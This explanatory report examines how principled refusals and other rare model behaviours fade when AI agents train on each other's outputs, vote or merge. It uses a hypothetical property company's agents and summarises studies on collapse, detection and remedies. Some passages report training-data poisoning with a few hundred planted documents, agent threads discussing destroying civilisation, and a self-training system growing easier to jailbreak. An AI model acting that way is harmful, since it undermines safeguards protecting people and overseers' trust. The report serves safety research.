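When models train on one another's outputs, a behaviour that a few of them always show can become one that all of them show occasionally. Its average frequency across the models stays the same, but a later vote can then remove it from every model. The outcome depends largely on which models learn from which, and on how much of its own data each model keeps. Experiments on groups of models have measured prediction error, writing style, puzzle-solving and resistance to jailbreaks, but none has tracked a principled refusal. The results below for the property company's agents are therefore derived, on the assumption that each model exactly copies the frequencies in its training data.

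### From three firm refusers to twenty unreliable ones

Suppose the property company replaces its 20 agents, three of which always refuse to write the misleading letter, with 20 copies of the successor trained on their pooled records. Each copy refuses only 15% of the time, so anyone who wants the letter can ask again.

Pooling does less harm if one refusal is enough to stop the letter. If five different agents had to approve it, at least one would refuse 60% of the time among the old agents and 56% among the new ones.

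The order of pooling and voting also matters. Voting within each old agent before pooling leaves the successor's refusal rate at 15%, while voting among the successor's own responses cuts it to 2.7% in one round.

Exchanging only some records has the same effect as pooling them all, but more slowly. Suppose the next version of each agent learns 90% from that agent's latest records and 10% from the pool. After t generations, the three refusing agents refuse with probability 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.9^t. That is 91.5% after one generation and 45% after ten, when the other 17 agents refuse about 10% of the time. The refusing agents drop below one half in the ninth generation, after which a majority vote among their own responses would make refusal less likely.

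If each agent had voted among five of its own responses after every exchange from the start, and trained on the winners, the three refusing agents would have returned to refusing more than 99% of the time after each round. Voting within each agent can therefore preserve a firm minority of agents if it starts before their behaviours blend, but the same vote after blending removes the behaviour.

### Who learns from whom

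Developers usually keep some of their original data, which limits the blending. Published descriptions of the Llama, GPT and Phi models suggest that their developers reuse old data. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) describe a group of developers who each retrain on a mixture of shared public data, their own private data and new text drawn equally from everyone's latest models. In experiments with language models, Vu and colleagues found that training on one another's outputs can introduce a model to concepts missing from its own data, but can also make models perform more alike on the tasks they share.

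If half of each agent's training data were always its original records and the other half came from the pool, refusal rates would stop converging and settle at 57.5% for the three refusing agents and 7.5% for the others. The three agents would still refuse more often than not as long as the pool supplied less than about 59% of their data.

The direction of the exchange can matter more than the number of models on each side. Liu and Han (2026) report in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* that Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) represent who trains on whose output as a directed graph and prove that the graph's structure determines which models collapse.

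Under plain copying, a minority disposition could even spread if the minority influences every other model and isn't influenced in return. Suppose the three refusing agents learn only from each other, while the other 17 take 10% of their training data from the three and the rest from their own group. The 17 never refuse at first, but after t generations their refusal rate is 1 − 0.9^t, which passes one half in the seventh generation and approaches 100%. Even a small vote can prevent this. If the 17 also took a vote among five of their own responses in each generation, their refusal rate would stay at about 1%.

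### Blending inheritance

In the nineteenth century, many biologists thought that offspring were an average of their parents. Fleeming Jenkin objected in 1867 that a rare, useful trait would then lose half its strength at every cross and soon disappear. Gilestro argues that averaging models dilutes a rare capability in the same way.

He proves this for a simple model of inheritance. Suppose each parent model has a probability q of having a certain behaviour, and the behaviour has frequency p in any parent that has it. If a new model learns from the average of its parents' outputs, the expected frequency is

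q × p,

whatever the number of parents. For the letter, q is 3/20 and p is 1, so the result is 15%. Adding more agents with the same mix of dispositions would neither raise nor lower that figure.

Averaging has little effect on the chance that a rare behaviour survives at all. Suppose refusals of some unusual request make up one in 10,000 responses from the three agents and never come from the rest. If the successor learns from 1,000 responses, the chance that the sample includes at least one such refusal is 1.4% if they all come from one agent picked at random, and 1.5% if they come equally from all 20. The chances are similar because averaging makes the source more likely to contain the behaviour but makes it proportionally rarer there.

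With 100,000 responses, those chances become 15% and 78%, so averaging is much safer for behaviours that the sample is large enough to include. But averaging doesn't keep those behaviours consistent. A successor that copied one random agent would have a 15% chance of always refusing to write the letter, while one trained on the average would certainly refuse sometimes but never reliably.

### Keeping specialists separate

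Gilestro also describes a "union" of the parents, which gives each behaviour the frequency it has in the parent that shows it most often. Unlike the average, a union retains more of the rare behaviours as the number of parents grows. Developers can do this in practice through routing, which keeps each specialist model intact and sends each task to the model trained for it.

Gilestro compared routing with averaging by training specialist models for list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic. Each combined the same frozen base model with its own small set of extra weights, called an adapter. He merged specialists by averaging their adapters, which differs slightly from the averaging in the proof because averaging two networks' weights does not average their outputs.

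On hard tasks with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the merged model got 41% of answers right, the same as the best specialist, while routing got 50%. Routing won in all three training runs. With an unrelated 1.7-billion-parameter model, merging scored 17% and routing 33%. On easier tasks, merging worked well and even produced models that beat every specialist. At 7 billion parameters, the merged model scored 87% and the best specialist 81%. Gilestro's explanation is that averaging does damage only where the base model lacks the skill, because only then is there something to dilute.

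These specialists had complementary skills, and one model can be good at both arithmetic and list puzzles, but a model asked for the letter must either write it or refuse. A closer parallel is another experiment in which Gilestro taught two language models opposite answers to the same ambiguous questions, such as a request to sort a list in an unspecified direction. Each model scored 23% to 25% when judged by its own convention, but the merged model scored only 2%, 12% and 16% in three runs. Merging models with separate skills caused no such damage, even after much longer training.

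Repeated merging can be worse than a single bad merge. Gilestro ran three lines of language models for six generations, teaching each line one new skill per generation. Lines that had to merge with another line every generation reached an average accuracy of 65% and then fell to 27%. Lines that never merged finished at 80%.

Routing would preserve the three refusing agents, but they would protect tenants only if the company sent them the requests for misleading letters. A router trained to complete as many tasks as possible would learn to send those requests to the other 17. Gilestro's tests used an answer key to determine which specialist was best at each task, but nothing similar exists for most refusals.

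Without an outside standard, agreement may take its place. In the complete version of Gilestro's 60-agent simulation, which the previous section described, each agent's score was

g × true quality + (1 − g) × agreement with the group,

and the agents came close to the best possible solution. The wrong consensus came from the version with g set to 0, which rewarded only agreement.

The scoring rule shows how much weight an outside check might need. Suppose refusing the letter has a true quality of 1, writing it has a true quality of 0, and agreement is the share of the other agents that do the same. A refusing agent agrees with 2 of the other 19, and a complying agent with 16. Refusal then scores higher only if g, the weight on the outside check, exceeds 14/33, or about 42%. Below that weight, selection would still remove the three refusing agents, even though they always scored higher on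 the outside check.

### Does it help to have more models?

A population of different models might resist collapse better than one large model. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested this by dividing a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. Each copy trained on its own share and then generated continuations. The researchers shuffled all the continuations together, divided them equally among the models and repeated the process for ten rounds. After each round, they measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

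The single model did best at first because it had the most human-written text to learn from, but it deteriorated quickly. Averaged over all ten rounds, using four models worked best for both OPT-125m and GPT-2. With a larger version of OPT, using 16 worked best. Replacing 10% of the generated text with original text in each round improved the results, particularly for the single model, but barely changed how many models worked best.

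The reason the larger groups did better is harder to identify. In a group of 16, each model trains on a sixteenth of the text in each round, so it may deteriorate more slowly simply because it trains on less generated text. Hodel and West accept that this is part of the explanation, but they also think that models benefit from text they couldn't have written. In their further tests, no single factor accounted for the whole effect.

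Their design probably does little to preserve rare behaviours. If each model exactly copied its share of the data, pooling and reshuffling the outputs would cause almost as much drift as training one model on everything. The advantage must therefore come from how real networks depart from exact copying. The advantage is also an average over models tested one at a time on prediction error, which can improve while rare content disappears.

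The property company could adopt a different kind of diversity by never shuffling the agents' records. If each agent's successor learned only from that agent, the successors of the three refusing agents would see only refusals, and neither drift nor a vote within each line would remove the behaviour. The company could still lose it by retiring those three lines.

### When one supplier writes most of the text

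Text from different models probably won't enter future training data in equal amounts. Liu and Han cite an estimate, from a survey of 495 US businesses, that three providers receive 88% of spending on API access to language models. Other models might come to write more like those of the leading provider.

Liu and Han found little sign of this in a group of eight open models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. In each of five generations, every model wrote continuations of short human-written prompts. The researchers combined these into a pool of 2,100 texts and trained each model on the whole pool, starting again from its original weights. They varied the share of the pool that came from Microsoft's Phi-2 from 12.5%, an equal share, to 90%.

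With equal shares, all eight models drifted in the same direction. Common function words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per 1,000 words, so the prose increasingly became a chain of loosely related words. Increasing Phi-2's share did not bring the other models closer to its text, and at 90% they ended up further from it than with equal shares.

Phi-2 mainly affected how quickly the models changed. Liu and Han used another model to represent the content and style of texts as numbers, then averaged these to give each model a position in each generation. The positions of the models in the equal-shares group formed a path. For each model in the other groups, they found the nearest point on this path, so they could measure separately how far the model lagged behind and how far it had moved off the path. After allowing for random differences between runs, delay accounted for 72% of the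 combined effect in one run with a 90% share and 64% in another. After five generations, these groups were 2.7 and 2.5 generations behind the equal-shares group.

The likely reason is that Phi-2 changed slowly when it trained mostly on its own text, so it kept giving the others text from an earlier stage. The result depends on which model supplies the text. When Phi-2 wrote half the pool, the group fell 0.8 and 1.3 generations behind in two runs, but when Qwen3-1.7B wrote half, the group did not slow down.

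The direction of the drift came from a setting that all the models shared, which penalised words a text had already used. Function words are the ones that writers repeat most. When Liu and Han removed the penalties, function words became more common and the models began to repeat themselves. A rule that every developer applies, such as keeping only the records of completed tasks, could likewise affect refusals more than which supplier is largest. This is an inference, since the experiment measured style in models that had not been trained as assistants.

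If the models copied their training pool exactly, a dominant agent would have a much stronger effect. If one of the 20 agents wrote 90% of the records and always complied, refusals would make up only 1.6% of the pool. If that agent was one of the three that always refuse, refusals would make up 91%. The models in the experiment shifted far less, probably because each trained only once on a small pool and then started afresh. Liu and Han suggest that models converge on a dominant supplier only if its influence can accumulate in their weights, as it could if a company kept retraining the same agents.

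### Does safety always decay in a closed society of agents?

In early 2026, AI agents began posting, commenting and voting on Moltbook, a site modelled on Reddit. In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the site to illustrate their broader argument that no society of agents can keep improving itself, remain isolated from human input and stay safe at the same time.

Their argument represents human standards as an ideal distribution of outputs, π*, and measures safety by how far the agents' distribution has moved from it. In each round, the agents generate a finite set of outputs and train on it. Because nothing from outside enters the system, its information about π* can't increase. Safe outputs that are rare enough will often be missing from the sample, so training does nothing to maintain them. Their probability then falls, and the agents move further from π*.

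The proof shows only that information can't increase, which is weaker than the conclusion that it must decrease. A system that copied itself exactly would keep all of it. For example, if the three agents that never write the letter trained only on their own records and copied their refusals exactly, they could go on refusing indefinitely while improving at other tasks.

The proof derives the decline by also assuming that when a kind of output and everything similar to it are missing from the training data, the probability of that kind of output shrinks by at least a fixed fraction, apart from a small allowance for error. Real models don't always behave this way. In the experiments described earlier, training on mathematics alone mostly left the rate of harmful responses about the same, although adding harmless instructions raised it. Wang and colleagues write in their title that safety is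 "always vanishing", but in their final result they claim only that isolated systems "typically" degrade.

Their measure of safety also counts some changes as less safe that are not unsafe in the ordinary sense. A model that replaced all its explained refusals with one stock phrase would move away from π* even if it still refused every harmful request. The argument may therefore describe the loss of principled refusals better than it describes a general loss of safety.

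The examples from Moltbook don't test the theorem. Wang and colleagues selected striking threads, including one in which agents developed an invented religion called Crustafarianism and another in which they discussed destroying human civilisation. They don't report how common such threads were, and they give no evidence that the agents' models had been retrained on the posts, which the theorem requires. In one of their examples of collusion, agents responded to a leaked access key by warning others not to use it and advising its owner to replace it.

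Moltbook wasn't isolated from people either. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis which found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, suggesting that human operators prompted many of the posts.

The more relevant evidence comes from an experiment with two small systems based on Qwen3-8B. In one, a questioner and a solver trained each other by reinforcement learning. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in a shared memory. Over 20 rounds, the first system became easier to jailbreak, and the average harmfulness of its responses under attack rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a 1-to-5 scale. The second declined more slowly on that test but lost more accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

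These declines are consistent with the theory, but they don't show that isolation caused them. Wang and colleagues describe no comparison system that received the same amount of training with some human input. The attack was also already producing quite harmful responses before the first round, with a starting score of 3.6. If the second system changed only its stored memory, its decline can't come from the mechanism in the proof, which works through retraining.

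### Training on what agents post

A comparison with human-written text can change how we interpret such a decline. Brach and colleagues collected about 232,000 posts from Moltbook's first 12 days and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on them, using light, medium and heavy training. They then did the same with an equal number of Reddit samples. The table shows accuracy on TruthfulQA and another model's rating, out of 100, of how well responses aligned with human values.

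| Training | TruthfulQA, Moltbook | TruthfulQA, Reddit | Alignment, Moltbook | Alignment, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 36.6% | 93.1 | 93.1 |
| Light | 23.1% | 20.9% | 90.6 | 92.5 |
| Medium | 21.2% | 21.3% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Heavy | 18.7% | 21.4% | 92.5 | 86.9 |

The fall in accuracy from 36.6% to 18.7% probably comes mostly from fine-tuning an assistant on social media posts, whoever wrote them. Training on Reddit posts caused almost as large a fall. The small extra loss after heavy training on Moltbook could be due to the agents' text, but one model and one test are too little to establish that.

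The alignment ratings are harder to interpret. They fell most after medium training and were almost back to normal after heavy training on Moltbook. The margins of error for medium training are large, about 15 points for Moltbook and 17 for Reddit. Brach and colleagues warn that their three training levels differed in several settings, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of longer training.

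Neither test counted refusals, but the posts suggest how training on a pool of agents' writing might affect them. An automated classifier rated two-thirds of the posts as neutral in tone and most of the rest as positive. Another found anger to be the main emotion in only 63 posts. A principled refusal need not be angry, but it involves open disagreement, which may be scarce in such a pool. Brach and colleagues suggest that agreeable posts attract more votes and that agents then adapt to what is popular. If a developer trained a model only on the most popular posts, dissenting posts could be rarer in the training data than on the site.

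## How can a loss be detected and prevented?

To detect the loss of a rare behaviour, a developer has to test for it directly, with enough samples and the right prompts. Preventing the loss is harder, because most rare outputs are mistakes, and a method that protects rare outputs will protect the mistakes too. Several remedies, including adding outside data, rewarding unusual answers and checking answers with a tool, have worked in experiments on mathematics, images and short stories. No published experiment appears to have used any of them to protect a principled refusal, so their value for that purpose is an inference.

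### How many samples a test needs

If a behaviour has frequency p, the chance that n independent samples contain no example of it is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, so a tester needs about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour with a frequency of 1%. Measuring a decline takes many more samples. The last column of the table shows how many a tester needs from each model, old and new, for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the rate has halved.

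| Refusal rate in the old model | Samples to see at least one refusal | Samples from each model to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 19 | About 275 |
| 5% | 59 | About 900 |
| 1% | 299 | About 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 47,000 |

Testing early takes the fewest samples. In the property company's case, one round of voting cut refusals of the misleading letter from 15% to 2.7%, and about 80 samples from each model would probably be enough to detect a fall that large. After a second round, the company would need about 16,600 samples to be reasonably sure of seeing at least one refusal.

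Taking more samples doesn't help if the prompts don't elicit the behaviour. A model might always refuse to falsify clinical trial records but be asked to do so only once in 1,000 requests. A tester sampling ordinary traffic would need about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of including one of these. A tester who wrote such a request would see the refusal at the first attempt, but thinking of the request is difficult.

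When there are several models, the tester also has to sample enough of them. If three of twenty agents always refuse to write the letter, a random selection of five misses all three 40% of the time. Testing twelve agents reduces that risk to 5%. The company should record each agent's results separately.

### A stable count can hide a loss

Counting examples of a behaviour can miss a change in what those examples are like. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained small image generators on pictures of T-shirts and bags, 20% of them bags. In each of six rounds, they trained a new generator on 72 real images and 56 images from the previous generator, with noise added to the generated ones. A fixed classifier counted the bags and identified the typical ones, defined as those it recognised at least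 as confidently as the median real bag.

After six rounds with added noise, the classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but typical bags had fallen to 57.4% of their share in the real data. In each round, the noise turned some T-shirts into images that the classifier labelled as bags, and made many of the typical bags less typical. Without the noise, typical bags fell only to 81.9% of their original share.

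By analogy, a model's refusal rate could stay at 15% while its refusals shift from principled to stock ones, which is another reason to count the two separately. The comparison is loose because the experiment used one pair of image classes and its added noise has no exact counterpart in language model training.

The same experiment tests the assumption, used in the calculations for the property company, that each model copies the proportions in its training data. Under that assumption, a line of generators would lose more than half of its typical bags in 3.7% to 21.7% of cases, depending on the settings. The observed rates were roughly twice as high, at 7.8% to 42.2%. Zhang and colleagues made better forecasts by training many separate generators for a single round and measuring how each responded to its data. Those forecasts were off by 3.1 percentage points on average, compared with 10.8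 for forecasts that assumed simple copying. But this method can take thousands of short training runs, which would be impractical for a large language model.

### Warning signs during training

A model's outputs can become less varied before its test scores fall. Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, repeatedly trained a small language model on its own children's stories and measured its entropy on 2,000 fixed prompts. In all five runs, an internal decline came before visible collapse, which Zhang defined as a lasting fivefold rise in perplexity from its lowest point. The internal decline usually began when entropy fell below half its starting value. In the median run, it began at generation 4, and visible collapse came at generation 6.

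The two-generation warning depends partly on those thresholds, since waiting for a fivefold rise means failure is declared late. In a further test with GPT-2, entropy did not fall below half until generation 4, when perplexity had already more than doubled from its lowest point. The earlier decline in entropy was more informative, because it occurred in each of the first three generations, while perplexity was still better than at the start.

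Low entropy can also be a false alarm. When 10% of GPT-2's training text was real, entropy fell below half by generation 2 but later recovered, and the model never collapsed.

An early warning is useful because models from later generations are harder to repair. Zhang briefly retrained saved models from one of the story runs with 0.5% real data. This brought perplexity down to 57 for the generation 4 model, but only to 124 for the generation 8 model. With four times as much training and 10% real data, both recovered to between 36 and 39.

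Zhang also tried automatically reducing the share of model-written text as entropy fell. This prevented collapse, with a final perplexity of 11.9, but a fixed share of 27% did slightly better, at 10.9. A developer wouldn't have known to choose 27% in advance, because it was the average share the automatic method had used. Still, most of the benefit seems to come from using less model-written text, and little from the timing of the reductions.

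Average entropy would probably not reveal that a model had lost one kind of refusal, because the loss might affect only a few of the 2,000 prompts. Entropy can also stay high while a model loses whole strategies, as the self-distillation experiments showed. A developer could include sensitive requests in the fixed set and track the responses to each one separately.

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) propose the flip rate as a warning sign for majority-vote training. The flip rate is the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one training step to the next. It rises while answers compete and falls once one answer dominates. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500. On the problems that the model ended up getting worse at or never solved, correct answers received about 58% of the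 votes early in training but almost none by the final third. The flip rate fell before test accuracy declined.

Much of this damage did not show in average accuracy. Lin and colleagues classed 53.8% of the problems as degraded and only 0.2% as newly learned, yet reported that average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. If the model could no longer solve any of the degraded problems, its accuracy could not have exceeded 46.2%. Either the model still solved some of them some of the time, or the two results come from different points in training.

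The flip rate would not detect the loss of refusals in the letter example. With 64 samples and a refusal rate of 15%, compliance wins practically every vote from the start, so the majority never changes. The measure works better for behaviours whose initial rate is near 50%.

### Adding outside data

A common remedy for drift is to add data from outside the loop to each generation's training set. Gilestro worked out how much is needed when each model copies its data exactly. If outside examples are a small minority of the data, the share of the original diversity that survives in the long run is approximately

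2m/(2m + 1),

where m is the number of outside examples added in each generation. One example preserves two-thirds of the diversity and ten preserve 95%, however much model-written data surrounds them. What matters is the number of outside examples, not their share of the training set.

Preserving overall diversity does not guarantee that a particular behaviour survives. If the behaviour has frequency p in the outside data, the chance that m outside examples include it at least once is about 1 − e^(−mp). With 1/p examples, that chance is about 63%. A behaviour that appears once in 10,000 outside examples would need about 10,000 of them in every generation to have that chance of being included each time. This is a minimum, since a single copy can disappear when the next model learns from a sample.

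Outside data should also match the topic of the behaviour it is meant to protect. In one simulation, Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics and added a fixed number of outside examples. About half of a topic's rare items survived when all the examples came from that topic, but only 7% survived when the examples were spread across all ten. For the property company, a few hundred requests to mislead tenants would probably protect refusals better than thousands of ordinary business letters.

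Trained networks followed the rule less closely. The image network that had narrowed to one kind of handwritten digit kept all thirty kinds when about 10% of its data were real, about twice the share that the exact model needed. Outside data alone may not be enough, since typical bags became rarer in the bag experiment even though more than half of the training images were real.

The rule also applies only to drift, not to voting. Suppose the company trains each generation on 2,000 responses, each chosen by a vote among five, plus ten outside records with a refusal rate of 15%. The vote removes nearly all the refusals from the 2,000, so the overall refusal rate settles at about 0.07%. If outside records made up half of the data, it would settle at about 7.7%. Under voting, the share of outside data therefore matters, and a handful of examples can't offset the selection.

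A small number of examples can also preserve or introduce harmful behaviour. Gilestro cites research on poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data. It found that about 250 documents were enough to teach a rare behaviour to models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger ones trained on twenty times more data. The main work in using outside data is therefore checking it, which for refusals means having someone judge whether each one is justified.

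### Rewarding answers that lose the vote

Changing the reward used in training can also preserve variety. Zhou, Liang and colleagues' *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) describes EVOL-RL, a method that gives responses with the majority answer a reward between 0.5 and 1, and responses with other answers a reward between −1 and −0.5. Within each group, responses whose reasoning differs more from the rest receive a higher reward. The method also encourages varied word choices and allows larger increases in the probability of rare but successful responses.

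EVOL-RL preserved more correct minority answers than TTRL when Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500. Among problems where the majority answer was wrong, the share with at least one correct response fell from 45.1% to 38.3% between training steps 40 and 105 under TTRL, but rose from 45.3% to 55.5% under EVOL-RL.

Variety also improved results on problems that were not in the training data. The table shows Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on AIME 2025 after training on AIME 2024.

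| Training | Correct on a single attempt | Correct at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 30.0% |
| TTRL | 4.6% | 18.5% |
| EVOL-RL | 17.1% | 42.0% |

The improvement depends on the other components as well as the novelty reward. When the model trained on MATH-500, removing the novelty reward cut its 16-attempt score on AIME 2024 from 43.2% to 27.0%. When it trained on AIME 2024, removing the other components often hurt performance more than removing the novelty reward did.

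EVOL-RL would still make refusals rarer. It gives the lowest reward, −1, to any response without a number in the expected format, which would include every refusal. Even if refusals counted as valid answers, the highest-scoring refusal would earn −0.5 and the lowest-scoring letter answer 0.5. In that case, if 10 of 64 responses were refusals and novelty scores were spread evenly among the refusals and among the letter answers, GRPO would give refusals advantages between about −1.8 and −2.7, compared with −2.3 under TTRL. Refusals that cite details of the case would probably fall near −1.8 and stock refusals near −2.7, so the method might slow the loss of principled refusals without stopping it.

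TTRL-Guard, a method from Lin and colleagues, gives a small positive reward to any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes, as long as the flip rate is high. It also reduces the rewards on unstable problems, and skips some updates on problems where answers once competed but one now dominates. On Llama-3.2-3B, the method cut the share of degraded problems from 60.2% to 28.0%.

Refusals that occur 15% of the time would rarely qualify for that protection, because they would need a quarter of the 64 votes, or 16, and would reach that number only about one time in 40. The majority would also be too stable to trigger the reward. The threshold makes sense in mathematics, where an answer with only a few votes is usually wrong, but it excludes the rarest dispositions.

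RESTRAIN, the method by Yu and colleagues that treats every sampled answer as a possible label, has no such threshold. If refusals had 10 of 64 votes and the weights were proportional to votes, the combined advantage of each refusal would be about −1.6. This is a smaller penalty than the −2.3 under TTRL, but it would still make refusals less likely. RESTRAIN's actual weighting can favour common answers more strongly than proportional weighting does.

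The evidence for RESTRAIN is also weaker than its headline result suggests. With Qwen3-4B-Base, RESTRAIN almost matched training on an answer key, partly because it scored 80.9% on a science and mathematics exam, compared with 73.7% for the answer-key model. It scored lower than that model on all four mathematics benchmarks. With OctoThinker-8B, RESTRAIN averaged 35.8%, compared with 30.6% for TTRL and 39.6% for training on an answer key.

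### Training a model to present several views

Another approach rewards a model for including several viewpoints in one response. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to list perspectives on an everyday situation and then summarise them. The situations came from a collection that paired each one with perspectives written by models and reviewed by people. The method is named after the Overton window, the range of views that a society considers acceptable.

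The reward has three parts. The largest is coverage, the share of perspectives on the reference list that match one in the response. A program matches each perspective at most once, so the model can't get credit twice for the same idea. The other two parts reward the model for making its perspectives distinct and for using the required format.

Training roughly doubled coverage compared with the untrained model. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 16.6 on an automated test with an ordinary prompt and 27.2 when the prompt asked for several perspectives. After training, it averaged 46.7 with the ordinary prompt. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved to 43.9.

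A minority view on the reference list would earn a reward no matter how rarely the model had expressed it before. No method based on votes can offer this. But the result depends on who wrote the list, because a view missing from it earns nothing for coverage. The researchers also used a majority vote among language models when removing perspectives that looked like duplicates.

The method also protects what a model mentions, but not necessarily what it does. To preserve the refusal, the company would have to reward the model for declining the request rather than for describing the reasons to decline.

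### Checking answers from outside the model

An outside check can preserve a correct minority answer when the answer can be verified. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives extra votes to responses checked with code, which raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on AIME 2024 to 20.8%, compared with 15.8% under TTRL. The method requires an extra program for every response, and the language model that writes the programs can make mistakes.

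*JURY-RL* (2026) relies more on outside checks. It uses the vote to propose an answer and a formal proof to decide whether to accept it. Its analysis also shows that, when votes are unchecked, GRPO penalises each dissenting response more heavily as agreement grows. A refusal has an advantage of −2.3 when ten of 64 responses are refusals, but −7.9 when it is the only one.

A lawyer or a database of housing law could show that the letter to the tenants is false, even though a proof can't settle whether a model should refuse. If the company discarded every letter shown to be false, only the refusals and any honest letters would remain for training. This would work only for refusals that rest on a fact rather than a judgement.

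### Keeping some prompts out of the vote

A developer could also exempt prompts that raise ethical questions from voting. The closest evidence is the test in which Khattar and colleagues cancelled most rewards on harmful prompts, after which the rate of harmful responses no longer fell. An exemption can therefore remove a vote's effect, but in that test the vote had made the model safer.

Identifying which prompts to exempt is harder. A filter for sensitive topics might miss the letter to the tenants, which resembles an ordinary business letter. The model's responses may be a better guide. The company could exempt any prompt for which at least one sampled response is a refusal, and have a person review the prompt.

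Larger voting groups would make this trigger more reliable, although they also make a minority response less likely to win the vote. At a refusal rate of 15%, a group of five contains at least one refusal 56% of the time, while a group of 64 almost always does. At a rate of 1%, a group of 64 contains one 47% of the time. The vote already requires these samples, so the main extra work is the review, and much of it would be spent on excessive refusals. This proposal rests on arithmetic, and no published experiment appears to have tested it.

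The reviewer would then have to decide what to do with each exempted prompt. Dropping it would avoid training the model directly against refusal, but training on other prompts could still weaken refusal, as happened when Khattar and colleagues added harmless instructions. Training on all the samples without a vote would keep the refusal rate near 15%. Training only on refusals that the reviewer judged justified could make refusal more reliable.

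### Storing earlier models

Once every current model has lost a behaviour, an earlier model may be the only remaining source of it. Gilestro compares stored models to a seed bank, from which a plant population can recover variants lost among its living members. His simulations show why the stored copy should predate the loss. When a simulated population's own collapsed output became the new standard, the population never recovered the missing items, even with outside data, because that data also came from the collapsed standard.

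He also tried merging with stored models in his six-generation merging experiment. The table shows average accuracy at the end.

| Rule in each generation | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Merge with a current model from another line | 27% |
| Merge with the line's own ancestor from three generations earlier | 66% |
| Merge only if the result scores at least as well as the unmerged model | 79% |
| Never merge | 80% |

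Merging a model with an ancestor did much less damage than merging it with a contemporary, probably because a model shares its ancestor's conventions for answering questions. But it was still worse than not merging, so the result supports merging with an ancestor only when a merge is necessary.

Merging may be a poor way to restore a lost refusal. Gilestro found that merging works badly when two models give conflicting answers to the same request, and here the stored model would refuse to write the letter while the current model would write it. The company could instead run such requests through the stored model and add its justified refusals to the training data. It could also use the stored model as a baseline for tests, or keep using it for sensitive requests.

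Storing a model costs little compared with training one, but the company has to save it before anyone notices a loss. The stored model also keeps its old faults, so its refusals would need the same review as any others. A rule that rejects harmful merges protects refusals only if the score used to judge merges includes a test for refusals.

### Choosing which rare behaviours to protect

None of these remedies can determine from frequency alone whether a rare behaviour is worth keeping. *MS-TTRL* (2026) describes the problem for questions with several correct answers. Without an answer key, a method has to use frequency to judge both whether an answer is correct, which favours common answers, and whether it is underrepresented, which favours rare ones. Zhou and colleagues avoid this conflict in their mathematical analysis by assuming that correctness is known. They prove that a small reward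 for variety then makes the best possible model use every correct line of reasoning and no incorrect ones. If correctness is not known, the same reward could preserve errors.

Suppose the property company's model refuses to write the misleading letter 15% of the time, refuses to write an ordinary rent reminder 15% of the time, and threatens tenants with an illegal lockout in 15% of its replies to complaints. A method that protects any behaviour with that frequency would preserve all three. Only the first is worth protecting, so frequency alone can't determine which behaviours to protect.

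Someone therefore has to choose which behaviours to protect. Checking whether the reason in each refusal is true and relevant would probably remove most excessive refusals, but it doesn't settle who should do the checking. The letter benefits the company and harms the tenants, so a reviewer who answers only to the company may protect too few behaviours.

A list of protected behaviours also covers only cases someone has thought of. Training on varied examples might extend the protection to similar requests. The company could test this by training the model on refusals to mislead tenants and customers, leaving out requests to mislead employees, and measuring whether the model still refuses those.
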